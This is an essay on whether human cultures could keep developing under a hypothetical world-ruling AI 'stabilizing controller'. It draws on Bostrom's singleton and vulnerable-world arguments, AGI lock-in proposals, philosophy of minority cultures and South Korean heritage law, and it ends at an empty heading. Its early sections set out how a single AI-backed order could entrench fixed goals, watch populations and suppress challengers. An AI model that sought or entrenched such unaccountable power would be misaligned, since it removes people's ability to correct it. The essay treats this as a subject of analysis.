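# Preserved cultures and living traditions under a stabilizing AI controller

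## What a stabilizing AI controller is and what it would have to control

A stabilizing AI controller is a hypothetical single AI system, or a single governing body that relies on AI, with lasting power over the whole world and a commitment to prevent large conflicts. Philosophers and AI researchers have written about such orders since the early 2000s, mostly because of weapons and war, and have said little about human cultures. Cultures have always changed, mixed, split and competed, sometimes violently, and a ruler that ended war would affect all of these processes. It might also try to protect cultures, which can hold a practice in the form it had when the protection began. The question is whether human cultures could keep developing under such a ruler, or whether keeping them safe would fix them roughly as they are now.

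In a hypothetical case, about four thousand people live on a coast, fish for a living and speak a language nobody else speaks. They fought their inland neighbors for centuries until the controller ended the fighting. Now the elders also ask it for schooling in the old language, a ban on outsiders buying land in the villages, and a rule that every boy goes through the full initiation, which takes most of a year. The controller could grant all of this permanently. But some villagers in their twenties object. They want a three-week initiation that is open to girls, and they have started writing songs that mix the old language with the one people speak inland.

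If the controller enforces everything the elders ask for, it protects a people's way of life against some of the people themselves. If it refuses, buyers may own most of the land within a generation and the language may disappear, leaving little of the culture for the reformers to change. Protecting the land and leaving the initiation to the villagers may be a sensible compromise, but somebody would still have to decide which matters belong to the villagers. The controller would also have to act before philosophers agree on when a changed culture is still the same culture.

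A living tradition is a practice or way of life whose participants can revise, dispute, mix or abandon it. A preserved culture is one kept close to a chosen past form by an outside authority, or by rules that have outlasted its participants' wishes. A visitor might not be able to tell them apart, because the villagers could perform the year-long initiation in exactly the same way in both cases. The difference is whether they could drop it if they wanted to, so a custom that has stayed the same for three hundred years can still be a living tradition. Fossilization is the process by which protection turns a living tradition into a preserved culture.

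### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The definition requires a single final decision-maker and very little else. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere because those who follow it favor one another. A singleton "need not be monolithic", he wrote; it could contain a great many independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. A machine in that position might enforce a few background conditions, such as security,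 and most people might never notice it in daily life. It might even increase diversity on purpose, if diversity served its goals. That condition matters for the coastal villagers, because a machine that values variety as a means has no particular reason to keep the kinds that aren't useful to it.

His argument that a singleton could be stable is short. A singleton faces no rival of comparable power, so the remaining danger comes from inside, and surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might become good enough to stop internal challengers from ever emerging. He offered this as a possibility and gave no odds. (Mind control would more or less dispose of the cultural question, since people whose beliefs the ruler sets have no traditions of their own to revise. The harder cases are those in which the ruler watches and polices but leaves minds alone.)

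Bostrom also saw a drawback to such stability. When one state among many stagnates, its neighbors may invade, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may spread into it, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform. A singleton has no other societies outside it, so none of these would rescue a bad one. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself as insurance.

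### Why anyone would want one

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason to consider such an order despite these dangers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. If it had turned out in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, some small fraction of people would have done it, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. In a large population, that would be enough people to destroy many cities.

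Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited means to stop crimes before they happen, the world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would wreck civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

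Bostrom then considers four possible remedies. He argues that stopping invention altogether would itself be a catastrophe, but that slowing particular dangerous lines of research makes sense. Changing people's motives would have a limited effect, because if a weapon is easy enough to make, one remaining would-be destroyer is enough. He guesses that halving the number of such people might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. The remaining options are extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. To show what the policing could involve, he describes a world where everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software reports suspicious activity to human officers. He estimates that monitoring the entire world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP.

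His low opinion of changing motives is good news for cultures. If peace required peaceable beliefs in every head, the controller would have to govern upbringing, schooling and religion everywhere. On Bostrom's argument it should concentrate on stopping the act, because it cannot reliably remove the wish. (He allows an exception where only a few powerful states could do the damage, since a shift in the attitudes of even a few governments would then help a good deal.)

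Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was skeptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned about relying too much on governance. Bostrom himself lists cultural costs. Constant surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose itself on every part of life, and people who know they are being recorded may become bland and guarded. Global governance could also reduce useful competition and diversity among states.

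### How long its goals could stay fixed

Most traditions could recover from the mistakes of a ruler that kept the peace for thirty years, but not from those of one that lasted ten thousand. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from Forethought, which studies the arrival of advanced AI, that the longer span is technically possible. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim people could then build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

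The argument has three steps. The first is storage. Written rules don't cover every new situation, and nobody can ask the Bible's authors about a dilemma they never imagined. An institution could instead store its goals as whole AI minds that answer questions about new cases, with many copies in many places and digital error correction to keep each copy exact. The second step is faithful execution. AI systems could pursue the institution's goals without the other desires that human officials always have. Because these systems might drift as they learn, the institution could start fresh copies of the original, brief them in different ways about a hard case, and follow the majority. The last step is defense. An institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could watch everyone who might threaten it.

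Finnveden and his colleagues attach several conditions. Someone must first solve the alignment problem by learning to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set the institution up and give it the means to defend itself, and no stronger alien civilization can appear. They claim that all this is feasible and mostly leave aside how likely it is. They regard the middle step as the least certain, since they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that the institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could always choose complete stagnation if it feared drift, which is a grim prospect for living traditions.

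In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes death as a natural limit on how long any fixed set of values lasts, because new generations replace the people who held them. The young reformers on the coast would ordinarily win by waiting. But waiting gets them nothing if the controller has promised the elders a year-long initiation and can reload its original copy to check that it still interprets the promise as it first did. The promise would not need to be permanent at the start. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one.

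A controller with fixed goals could still let customs change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could preserve goals such as banning certain weapons or requiring people to revere a particular religion. Compulsory reverence would affect far more of culture than the weapons ban, which would leave nearly all of it alone. The three also suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. How much freedom cultures have therefore depends on what the institution's founders make permanent.

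Even a short list of fixed values might make cultures more alike. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population whose norms and AI systems shape one another, and finds that values set centrally by a developer exert a persistent centralizing pull on distinct subcultures, even where people influence each other only weakly. The paper leaves the long-term effect on real societies as an open question, but a controller that talked to everybody every day would be a very large version of the system it models.

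### Limited and extensive controllers

A limited controller stops only large-scale violence and catastrophe. An extensive controller also manages the tensions that might lead to them. Bostrom's argument supports only the limited kind. It requires the power to suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly condemns and to settle disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation, but not the power to make states cooperate on other matters. Others have proposed similarly narrow powers for a world authority. The lock-in argument supports a controller with roughly the same limits. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would need to control access to military power and unauthorized departures into space. They doubt that it would need to control ideas, because its essential supporters would be AI systems that popular opinion could not sway. The case for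 an extensive controller needs a further premise, that it is too dangerous to intervene in hostility only when someone reaches for a weapon.

In a border war, a limited controller and an extensive one would both begin by stopping the armies. The limited controller could then leave the dispute unresolved. Both countries could go on printing maps that show the disputed valley as their own and teaching their children to resent the other side. The extensive controller would try to settle the claim, and might rewrite the schoolbooks and discourage the annual march to the old battlefield. For many people there, that march may be a large part of what it means to belong to their country.

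A militant sect is a harder case because the timing matters. Bostrom mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that sought nuclear and biological weapons and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. A limited controller would watch for weapons and seize them, but leave the preaching, recruiting and communal houses alone. An extensive controller would step in earlier, perhaps when the sect began to teach that the world was about to end. At that stage, a group that will one day arm itself looks much like one that will settle down into an ordinary church, so the controller would often break up both. The limited controller would also affect the sect, since it has to watch closely enough to notice the weapons, and people behave differently when they are watched that closely.

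Suppose two language groups in one valley are in a bitter but nonviolent dispute over the only secondary school. A limited controller does nothing. Parents boycott classes, rival parties form, and in fifty years one language may have lost out to the other. An extensive controller, because such disputes sometimes turn violent, imposes a settlement with fixed teaching hours for each language and an official list of which families belong to which group. The valley stays calm, but the list doesn't let families switch groups or belong to both.

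The limited controller would allow some killing to continue, which is a serious drawback. A feud that kills ten people a year falls below its threshold and goes on unless local police deal with it. A limited controller could also easily become the other kind. Bostrom uses "technology" so broadly that ideologies and memes count as possible black balls, and a controller that took this literally could treat a doctrine as a weapon. Better forecasting adds to this risk because the earlier a controller can predict a massacre, the earlier it can justify stepping in, and the early stages of a massacre consist largely of speech, schooling and worship.

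### Four processes

Cultures develop in several ways at once, and a controller might leave one of them free while it blocks another. Change happens within one community as its practices shift over time. It comes largely from socialization, the upbringing, schooling and daily institutions through which people acquire a culture, because children never copy their parents exactly. Some change is deliberate, like the three-week initiation, and some is cultural drift, which nobody chooses for how well it serves the community. Contact happens when communities trade, intermarry, migrate or listen to each other's songs. It can produce new forms, such as the mixed-language songs on the coast, and it can wipe out old ones.

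Splitting, or schism, happens when one community divides into two that then develop separately. If the reformers moved down the shore and held their own initiation there, the coast might have two peoples in a century. But the reformers would need land to move to, and under Bostrom's definition the ruler allocates territory. A controller could therefore prevent most schisms without banning any, by never granting new land.

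Competition is the process by which some ways of life spread at the expense of others. Researchers who study cultural evolution call it cultural group selection when a trait spreads because the groups that hold it survive, grow, attract members or are copied more than other groups. Conquest is one way this happens. Bostrom says four things can correct a failing state: invasion, emigration, borrowed technology and the pull of a better example. Only invasion needs an army. A limited controller would abolish invasion but could leave the other three at work among the societies it governs. They may work less well alone, though, because rulers have often copied their neighbors out of fear, and no one under a stabilizing controller would have that reason to learn.

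## The difference between a culture changing and a culture ending

A controller that had promised to protect the coastal villagers' culture would need a way to tell whether it had kept the promise. Suppose that after forty years the initiation now takes three weeks, girls go through it too, the popular songs mix two languages, and fewer people fish. If the controller treats all of this as loss, it will reverse changes that the villagers made themselves. It could also make the opposite mistake of treating nothing as loss, and record normal cultural development while the villagers are absorbed into the population inland.

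Political philosophers have argued about this question since around 1990, because any state that gives minorities language rights, land rights or exemptions from general laws has to deal with it. The question is difficult partly because "preserving a culture" has two meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Culture* entry distinguishes preserving a group as a distinct group from preserving the practices and values that people think central to it at a particular moment. The villagers could get either one without the other.

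In *Rethinking Culture* (2011), the political philosopher Alan Patten describes a dilemma that critics put to anyone who wants to protect minority cultures. Defenders may treat a culture as a set of features that all its members share and nobody else does, a view philosophers call essentialism. That view is false, and acting on it harms the members who don't fit. Or defenders may treat cultures as fluid, overlapping and full of disagreement. Critics say that nobody can then tell one culture from another, or a changed culture from a vanished one, so nobody can say what the protection is for. A controller would face the same dilemma with far more power to act on a wrong answer.

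### Keeping the content

The simplest test is to list a culture's defining beliefs and practices and check whether people still have them. This test would suit a machine, which could record every ceremony on the coast and compare the recordings from year to year.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the classic objection to preserving cultures in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). Cultures grow, merge, adapt and sometimes wither. He argued that preserving one often means taking a favored "snapshot" of it and insisting that this version persist whatever happens around it. Someone has to choose which moment to preserve. Elders would probably choose the initiation of their own youth, but their great-grandparents may have done it quite differently. Countries with heritage laws, such as South Korea, and courts that judge whether a custom is authentic have had to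 make the same kind of choice.

A more flexible list, on which a person belongs to the coast if she holds enough of many coastal beliefs, doesn't help much. Patten points out that a high threshold excludes some people whom everyone regards as members, while a low one lets in outsiders. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz located culture in the public meanings of what people do rather than in their private beliefs, but members dispute those meanings too. The elders may understand the initiation as the way boys become men, and the reformers as the way villagers become adults. Either the two camps already belong to separate cultures, or one culture can contain both readings and the meanings don't mark its boundary.

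The content test is also hard on dissenters. If the controller protects a belief because it defines the coast, it sides against every villager who has stopped believing it. If one of the defining values is cruel, abandoning it still counts as the death of the culture.

Keeping the peace also makes it harder for the controller to preserve a culture. Waldron warned that real communal allegiances are as much about old hatreds of neighbors as old traditions. The villagers fought their inland neighbors for centuries, and their initiation for boys very likely had something to do with fighting. A complete list of the culture's contents would include the raids, so the controller would have to record the peace it keeps as a loss. More probably, it would leave the raids out, and then it would be protecting a version of the culture that no generation of villagers had lived.

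*Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework* (Waldron 2004) applies Karl Popper's criticism of nostalgia for tribal life to modern identity politics. Popper thought attempts to revive the old solidarity of custom were futile, because people who deal with many other societies and know their customs have learned to look critically at their own. A young villager who knows that inland boys have no initiation can still go through every step his grandfather did, but he has other options that his grandfather lacked, a difference that a recording of the ceremony would not show.

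The content test is a poor guide to whether a culture still exists, but it captures a good deal of why people care about their culture, which the alternatives miss. The elders love the year-long initiation itself, and hearing that their culture had survived without it would be little comfort to them. Patten concedes that some people value their culture for particular characteristics, and that his own account can't guarantee that those characteristics will last.

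### Leaving it to the members

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka wanted to defend minority cultures without freezing them. In *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) he distinguished a culture's structure, which is the cultural community itself, from its character, which is the values, customs and institutions the community has at a given time. The character can change while the community goes on.

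Kymlicka's example is Quebec. In the first half of the twentieth century, the Catholic Church ran most of the schools and hospitals that French-speaking Quebecers used and had great influence over politics and family life. During the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, the provincial government took over much of that work, and many people stopped going to Mass. In 1940, Catholicism would have been near the top of any list of French Quebec's defining features, so a devout Quebecer could have felt that her culture had died. But a controller that agreed with her, and had promised to protect Quebec, would have had to stop the Quiet Revolution against the wishes of the people carrying it out. That is a good reason to say, as Kymlicka does, that the culture changed its character and survived.

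Patten complains that Kymlicka never explains how to recognize a structure or count the structures in a society, but he finds a hint in one of Kymlicka's remarks. Kymlicka thinks it right and proper for a culture's character to change through its members' choices, but a different matter when outsiders' choices put its survival at risk. Kymlicka did not offer this as a definition, but it can serve as one. By this definition, a culture changes when its members choose to give up a practice and ends when outsiders impose the change.

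This choice test appeals to anyone who cares about freedom, and a controller could apply it with interviews and votes. Patten rejects it because of the case of Misael, which he takes from the ecologist John Terborgh. Misael belongs to the Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon, and is legendary in his home village for his skill with a bow and arrow. He moves his family to Boca Manu, a river port where people of many origins live. His archery is of no use there, so he takes menial work and puts up with being a second-class citizen. He does this for his children, because the missionary school in his village is bad and the school in town offers them a better life.

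The children will grow up speaking Spanish among people who are mostly not Machiguenga, and may well marry outside the group. Terborgh thinks that Misael's choice is typical and that the whole culture will disappear in a generation or two if others keep making it. Yet Misael chose to go, and nothing in the story suggests that poverty or oppression drove him out, so the result counts as change under the choice test. A skeptic may doubt that a man who must pick between a bad school and menial work is choosing freely. Patten answers that the story works equally well with a prosperous member of some minority who moves in search of something better. No family in either version chooses to end the culture, which disappears through the combined effect of their choices about schools and jobs.

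Terborgh explained the loss as a change in the culture's content, since the children won't be able to use a bow, speak the language or "think like a Machiguenga". Douglas Yu and Glenn Shepard replied that he was treating a culture like an unchanging species. The Machiguenga have been changing throughout their history, through dealings with the Incas, the Spanish, Protestant missionaries, and rubber and oil companies. Terborgh answered that those changes were incremental and this one is fundamental. But the Quiet Revolution was fairly fundamental too. Patten agrees with Terborgh that a culture is being lost, but looks for a better reason to think so.

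The choice test also goes wrong in the opposite direction, and a controller would run into this error on its first day. An outside power made the villagers stop raiding, and they lost a large part of their way of life as a result. By the choice test, the controller ended their culture when it ended the war, although the same parents went on raising the same children in the same language.

### Who brings up the next generation

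In Patten's view, Misael's children differ from the young Quebecers of 1960 in who brought them up. He holds that a culture continues as long as its existing members control the socialization of the next generation, however drastically the young revise it. If the members lose that control, the chain of transmission breaks, whether somebody took control from them or they gave it up. Misael's case can therefore count as a loss.

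Patten uses "socialization" very broadly, to include family and school but also workplaces, government offices, the media, popular culture and language itself. By his definition, members of a group control an institution if they hold most of its key positions, or if most of the other people taking part have already had some upbringing in the group. A school can therefore count as controlled by the group because of its teachers and managers, or because of its pupils' families.

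In the village, missionaries ran the school, but Misael's children would have sat beside other Machiguenga children and heard the language everywhere. In Boca Manu they still have their parents and some contacts at home, but other people control nearly everything else that shapes them. In Quebec the government replaced the Church, but French-speaking Quebecers had raised the people who made that change, and those people raised the next generation. Neither case requires judging which beliefs were essential.

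Patten treats a culture as a lineage. People share a culture to the extent that they had a common upbringing distinct from other people's. Patten compares this with the way most biologists think of a species, as a population that breeds apart from others, with no list of traits that every member must have. One person can share in more than one culture, for example by being both Californian and American.

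The account also allows one culture to have two successors. French culture and French-Canadian culture in 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, but they were plainly different from each other. They couldn't both have been identical to the culture of 1600, so continuing a culture must be something weaker than being the same culture. Patten takes this reasoning from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who applied it to persons who divide. By the same reasoning, if the elders and the reformers on the coast eventually lived apart, each group with its own initiation, both would be the real coastal people and owed protection, and the controller wouldn't have to choose between them.

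The test detects loss, and a controller could easily overlook that a loss is not always a wrong. Several states interrupted the transmission of indigenous cultures by force when they took children from their families and put them in state boarding schools. Misael interrupted it in his own family in the hope of something better. Transmission fails in both cases, but the controller would have strong reason to prevent the boarding schools and no obvious right to stop Misael.

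People may also keep an identity after they have lost the culture behind it. Patten cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who observed that Americans identify with ethnic groups more strongly than ever, even though the national economy, popular culture and intermarriage have ended most of the separate upbringing that once made those groups distinct. A controller that surveyed the coast and found 95 percent of people proud to be coastal would learn very little about whether they were still passing on their culture.

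Patten also admits that the number of cultures depends partly on which questions inquirers care about. Counties and families influence children too, but he counts a formative influence as a culture only when it is strong enough to matter morally. A controller would both decide which influences matter and allocate the land.

### Why passing a culture on is not enough

The political theorist Anne Phillips has objected that the people who control a group's upbringing may not speak for the whole group, and may use their position to enforce norms that many members would reject if they could. The reformers on the coast could make the same complaint. If the controller enforces the year-long initiation, coastal elders still bring up coastal children, so by Patten's test the culture has not ended, though it may have fossilized.

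The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State* (1994) that a state can't conserve a culture the way it conserves a species. An animal species survives if enough animals live and breed, but a culture continues only if the people who grew up in it become convinced that it is worth carrying on. A state can make this possible but can't guarantee it, because a guarantee would take away the freedom to accept or reject the culture, which its members need in order to keep it going. Habermas also thought that traditions in modern societies last only if later generations may criticize them, learn from other traditions and leave.

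Habermas's objection is compatible with Patten's biological comparison, because Patten uses species to explain what makes a culture distinct, while Habermas objects to a way of keeping one alive. Their approaches differ on cases like the Amish, a Christian community in the United States that lives largely separately. In the 1970s some Amish won the right to take their children out of school at 14 instead of 16. They argued that two more years of school would make young people more likely to leave, and that the community might then fade away. The exemption strengthens Amish control over Amish upbringing, so Patten's criterion counts it as helping the culture continue. Habermas would ask how easily a 20-year-old with that schooling could decide to leave.

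In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre calls a living tradition a "historically extended, socially embodied argument", partly about the goods that give the tradition its point. A hospital that carries on a tradition of medicine, for example, is partly made up of a long dispute about what good medicine is. MacIntyre rejected the conservative idea, which he associated with Edmund Burke, that the stability of tradition is opposed to reason and conflict. He thought a tradition that had come to fit that description was dying or already dead.

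On MacIntyre's account, the quarrel over the initiation is a sign that the tradition is healthy. Elders and reformers agree that the coast should have an initiation but disagree about what it is for. A controller that enforced either version would end the argument that kept the practice alive. MacIntyre's standard is therefore hard for an extensive controller to meet, because such a controller would try to calm disputes about what a people stands for, and might do so long before anyone was in danger.

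MacIntyre's standard can't replace Patten's, though, because it describes what a healthy tradition looks like from within. If a people's children all move to Boca Manu, those who stay may still be arguing vigorously when the last of them dies. A controller needs both standards, since it could make either mistake.

### Absorption by a stronger neighbor

The freedom to say yes or no does little for a people of four thousand who live beside millions. Charles Taylor argued for stronger protection in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), the essay to which Habermas was replying. He described Quebec's language laws, under which French speakers and immigrants could not send their children to English-language schools, firms with more than fifty employees had to operate in French, and commercial signs had to be in French. These laws aim to ensure that some people in later generations will want French,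 as well as to keep it available for those who do. Taylor accepted that a government with this goal takes a side on what a good life is. He thought it could still be liberal if it respected people who didn't share the goal and never restricted basic rights, such as protection against arbitrary imprisonment.

No government can fully follow the liberal alternative of leaving cultures alone. In *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Case for Supporting National Cultures*, Patten takes up Kymlicka's point that states have to choose the languages of courts and schools, draw internal boundaries and allocate broadcasting frequencies. Each of these choices helps some cultures and hurts others. Patten therefore defines laissez-faire more modestly, as a policy of supporting all cultures equally where the state can't avoid acting and otherwise refusing to help, even when a culture is about to disappear. A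 controller with authority over territory would face more of these unavoidable choices than any existing state.

One argument for laissez-faire is that if the villagers' way of life needs a large stretch of valuable shore and a separate school system, keeping it up uses resources that other people want. In the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of equality, people with equal starting shares should bear the cost their choices impose on others. By that reasoning, a culture whose members won't pay for it is too expensive, and subsidizing it would be unfair to everyone else. Kymlicka replied that nobody chooses to be born into a small and insecure culture. He argued that secure membership is part of the starting share, and that the state should compensate people who lack it, as it would for a handicap.

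Patten doubts that this reply works as it stands. He imagines two cultures, Small and Big, in which members of Small gradually start looking to Big to judge what is worth doing. It isn't obvious who loses. A granddaughter on the coast who has fully adopted inland values has plenty of things to do that make sense to her. Her grandmother, who keeps the old values, finds fewer and fewer people to practice them with. Kymlicka's argument fits the grandmother better, but it gives reason to help her for the rest of her life and doesn't obviously justify ensuring that there are coastal villagers in two hundred years. Taylor's goal of survival requires a commitment to the group's future, and Habermas denies that any state may guarantee that future.

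A community's size matters a good deal. A person can grow up entirely in French in Quebec and still have a wide choice of careers, religions and entertainment. An Italian speaker in the United States can't live that way in Italian, and neither can most Machiguenga in their own language, because their communities are too small and poor. Laws like Quebec's protect a society that can already offer nearly everything. The same rule would be a heavy burden on Misael's children, because it would shut them out of the good school in Boca Manu to save a culture that can't yet give them one as good.

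### When the controller does the teaching

Misael left because of the village school, and a powerful controller could fix the school without moving anybody. It could give each child an AI tutor that spoke Machiguenga fluently, taught mathematics better than anyone in Boca Manu, and had recordings of every good archer alive. Many parents would gladly accept the tutor, so the change would pass the choice test. It would also pass the content test, because the old practices would be in better condition than before.

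Patten's test gives a more worrying result, though this is an inference from his definitions, since he wrote in 2011 and did not discuss AI. If the controller decides what the tutors teach, members of the culture no longer hold the key positions in their children's schooling. His other route to control, through the other participants, would also be closed, because a child alone with a tutor has no classmates. Pupils in a missionary school at least have one another, and they bring their upbringing into the classroom. The same reasoning applies to songs, news and casual conversation if people get most of them from the controller's systems, since Patten counts media and forms of speech as part of socialization.

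The effect could be worldwide. Patten thinks distinct cultures depend on institutions under the control of different people. He also suggests that millions of families in one country may be less like millions of separate formative processes than like one process applied at millions of points. Billions of tutors answering to one controller would closely fit that description. They could teach each people its own dances, language and cooking, and the peoples might look as different as ever while a single authority brought up all their children. One likely result would be the centralizing pull on subcultures that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* found in its model, but cultures could be lost in Patten's sense even if no one's beliefs converged.

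The inference is weaker if the tutors shape only a small part of a child's upbringing, as they would if they taught only arithmetic. It is also weaker if the villagers run the tutors themselves, choosing the lessons, correcting mistakes and switching them off when they like. The controller could still overrule the villagers, but an authority that almost never uses such a power may leave parents and teachers in charge in practice. Canada's government, for example, has had a good deal of power over Quebec without bringing up its children. A limited controller that kept out of schools and media could pass the test, but an extensive one would have trouble, because it would usually reduce hostility by changing what children learn about their neighbors.

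Losing control might not be final. Patten allows that some cultures have come back after seeming to die out, usually because people who still identified with the culture sought out its remaining members, or its texts if no members remained. The controller's recordings would be better than anything revivalists have had so far. But if the last villagers who knew the initiation had died, their great-grandchildren would have to learn from the controller what the coast had been like.

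## How heritage protection fixes a practice in one form

Governments have protected songs, rituals and crafts by law since the mid-twentieth century, usually because they feared that the practices would soon disappear. A stabilizing controller that wanted to help the coastal villagers would probably start with these governments' methods, which can greatly limit how a practice can change, even when no official intends that.

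Officials usually select a practice, describe it, certify the people who may represent it, pay those people, and judge later performances against the description. If the controller did this for the initiation, it would write down the year-long version, license a few elders to lead it, pay them a salary, and send inspectors. Even without a ban on the three-week version, the reformers would have no license or salary, and the official description would make their initiation look like a mistake.

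South Korea has applied this procedure to folk culture since 1962, when a military government that had recently seized power passed the Cultural Property Protection Act. The act let the government designate skills and performances as "intangible cultural properties". Japanese colonial rule, the Korean War and the first years of industrialization had left many traditional arts close to extinction. The journalist Ye Yonghae had written for years about the surviving performers, many of them from the lowest ranks of the old society, and he thought state honors would make other Koreans respect them.

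### Selecting and describing

Under the 1962 act, an intangible cultural property had to have great historical or artistic value. This suited court music, but village games and ceremonies had never aimed at high art. The anthropologist Oh reports in *Legal and institutional domestication of the 2003 UNESCO Convention* (2025) that applicants therefore tended to present them in exaggerated form, with more ritual technique and artistry than before. He had traced this in an earlier study of Beopseongpo, where organizers built up the ritual side of a local festival to get it registered. The state then protected the changed version.

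The National Folk Arts Contest, which the government started in 1958, added to the pressure. The Korean scholars Hanhee Hahm and Yong Goo Kim describe it in a chapter of Wulf's *Handbook on Intangible Cultural Practices as Global Strategies for the Future* (2025). Winning the contest was the usual first step toward designation. Because many villagers had moved to the cities, local governments put middle and high school students into the big group performances. The contest drew attention to forgotten traditions and made villages proud of them, but it also led some regions to invent fake folklore.

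The judges made conflicting demands. *Aligning tradition and creativity* (Yates-Lu, 2019) cites one who wanted the 1963 contestants to preserve the original form exactly while also showing variety, teamwork, good timing and a higher artistic standard. Such demands could change a practice, as with Ganggangsullae, a women's song and dance under the full moon. The women used to stop and start, joke, and sing whatever they liked, and could go on for much of the night. For the 1972 contest, Bak Byeongcheon, a performer from a family of shamans, reorganized it into a formal thirty-minute piece. He later said that the version people now perform is his own composition, and that someone might one day research the old style and bring it back.

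The description then determines which version counts. In pansori, one singer performs a long tale in song, speech and gesture, accompanied by a drummer. Master singers used to prove themselves by adding passages of their own. When the state first designated pansori in 1964, it recognized different singers for different episodes of a single story, which still gave some credit to individual invention. In the 1970s the state switched to designating complete stories as passed down through one teacher's line, and pupils came under pressure to copy their teachers exactly. By 1989 the notes to a prestigious series of recordings praised singers for varying little or not at all from one recording to the next.

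These descriptions also served other purposes. The 1971 report that made the case for *Heungboga*, one of the five surviving pansori stories, played down Chinese influence and linked the tale to Mongolian stories and Korean shamanism. Critics add that the certified line of *Heungboga* lacks the last part of the story, which singers had dropped around 1900. The "original form" was therefore a snapshot, in Waldron's sense, of a piece that singers had recently shortened. Yang Jongsung and Keith Howard, whom Yates-Lu cites, object that once the state designates a form, nobody can correct it, even if later research shows that people originally performed the piece differently.

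A controller could document practices far more fully, recording every initiation on the coast for a decade and storing all the versions. This would help the reformers if the controller treated the archive as a record of how much villagers differ, but not if it used the archive to calculate a standard initiation, because their version would then be an outlier, however precisely it was recorded.

### Certifying, paying and judging

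From 1970, South Korea accredited "holders", people who had learned the original form and could perform it. Reforms in 1982 and 1983 added ranks below them. A beginner on a state scholarship trained for five years, could train for three more, took a government test to become a certified trainee, and might eventually become the holder's chief successor. A 2015 act includes an article headed "Prohibition of using similar titles" to stop other people from passing as certified.

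Certification keeps skills alive by giving masters a reason to teach, but it reduces the number of versions. The state could recognize only a few singers for each story, and other lines of teaching were neglected. A tradition can also come to depend on one person. The first holder of *Heungboga* died in 1979, and the state did not name a successor in her line until 2002. When that line needed a new holder again, thirteen singers auditioned in 2013, but no decision was made. Its last holder died in 2017, and the post was still empty in October 2018.

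Holders receive a monthly allowance, health insurance and help with hospital bills. These payments help people who might otherwise have to give up their art, but Hahm and Kim describe rivalry for selection, improper ways of securing it, and holders who became too dependent on officials. Provincial holders received smaller stipends than national ones, and master singers moved to Seoul for the audiences and better pay. Their pupils followed, and some provincial styles lost the people who might have carried them on.

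Practices that the state hasn't selected also lose money and attention. In *Excellence and authenticity*, the Japanese heritage specialist Aikawa-Faure (2014) found this in Korea and Japan, where unlisted traditions have disappeared or nearly disappeared while officials looked after the listed ones. A controller with enough money could avoid the problem by listing everything. But every practice in the world would then have a description and a certified representative, and so would face the other pressures.

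Half of the 100 points on the scoring sheet for pansori holders went to how far a singer retained the traditional style. Command of that style earned another 25, accurate words and rhythm 15, and expressive power 10. Singers had once earned their reputations by composing new episodes, but performing even a superb one could gain them few points and might lose them many. Experts in the art joined the auditions, but the Cultural Heritage Committee made the decision. South Korea's *Cultural Heritage Protection Act* (2010) opened that committee to professors, people who had worked in heritage management, and specialists in fields such as anthropology, architecture and tourism, but reserved no seats for performers. The act also aimed to keep every kind of heritage in its "original state".

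The case for inspection is stronger than this suggests. In the 1990s, a civilian government that was cutting regulation stopped requiring holders to perform in public every year. The heritage agency restored the requirement in 2008 because some holders' skills had noticeably declined. Yates-Lu is critical of the system but has no doubt that it saved many arts from dying out. Pansori was short of patrons in the 1960s because audiences preferred a newer kind of musical theater that had grown out of it.

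Without protection, there may have been much less pansori, so it would be wrong to compare the protected art with an imaginary one that had plenty of money and complete freedom. Korea fixed only the certified version in one form, and singers remained free to invent what they liked outside the system. But they risked having people call the result inauthentic, because the state had already defined authentic pansori. The effect would be far worse under a controller that lasted for thousands of years, since every generation of singers would have to give up official recognition to change anything.

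### From "original form" to "typical form"

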